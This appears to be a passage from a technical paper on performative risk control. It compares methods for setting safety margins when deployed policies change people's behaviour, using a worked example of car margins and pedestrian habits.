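Engineers who start with a margin of 2 metres and assume κ = 0.25 would set the next two margins to 1.04 and 0.85 metres. The measured need is 0.8 metres in both of the first two rounds, so an estimate of κ from those data would be zero. At 0.85 metres the habit collapses, and the engineers measure a need of 3 metres and raise the margin to 3.72. If the habit returns once cars keep their distance, the next two margins are 1.38 and 0.92 metres, and the habit collapses again. From then on, one round in three is unsafe. If the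 habit does not return, the margin settles at 3 metres.

The other methods fare differently in the same situation:

| Method | What the designer must know | Outcome when the habit collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case set of responses | every response that could occur | safe if the set includes the collapse, at a margin of 3 metres throughout |
| Long-run average coverage | that some margin is always enough | reaches 90% on average, with repeated collapses or a run of failures |
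| Performative risk control | a zero-loss option and an upper bound on sensitivity | no valid bound exists |
| Small changes to a safe policy | that the environment does not respond | the safe policy's records contain no sign of the collapse |
| Testing updates in the world they produce | a realistic evaluation of each update | detects the collapse only if the evaluation reproduces it |

Performative risk control has a further weakness if a jump occurs, because its threshold can move only away from the safe starting point. If new data show that the latest threshold exceeds the limit, the procedure stops and returns that same threshold. This is very unlikely under the theorem's assumptions, but a designer who is unsure of them should add a rule for moving the threshold back. The margin rule of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues already lets the margin grow again.

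Staged deployment doesn't reliably give a warning either. Suppose the pedestrians' habit lasts until a third of the cars on the road have cut their margins. A firm that extends its new policy to 1%, 5% and then 20% of cars would find no change in how people walk. At 50%, the habit would end everywhere, including around the cars that still used the old margin.

Going back to the old policy may not undo the damage. In the example, a margin of 2 metres was safe before the collapse but isn't afterwards, unless people regain the habit. Any method that falls back on a policy shown to be safe earlier has the same problem, because that safety may have depended partly on how people behaved at the time. A lender can avoid this by approving nobody automatically, since it then has no losses from automatic approvals however applicants behave. A car in moving traffic has no such option, since even stopping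 is safe only if the drivers behind it react in time.
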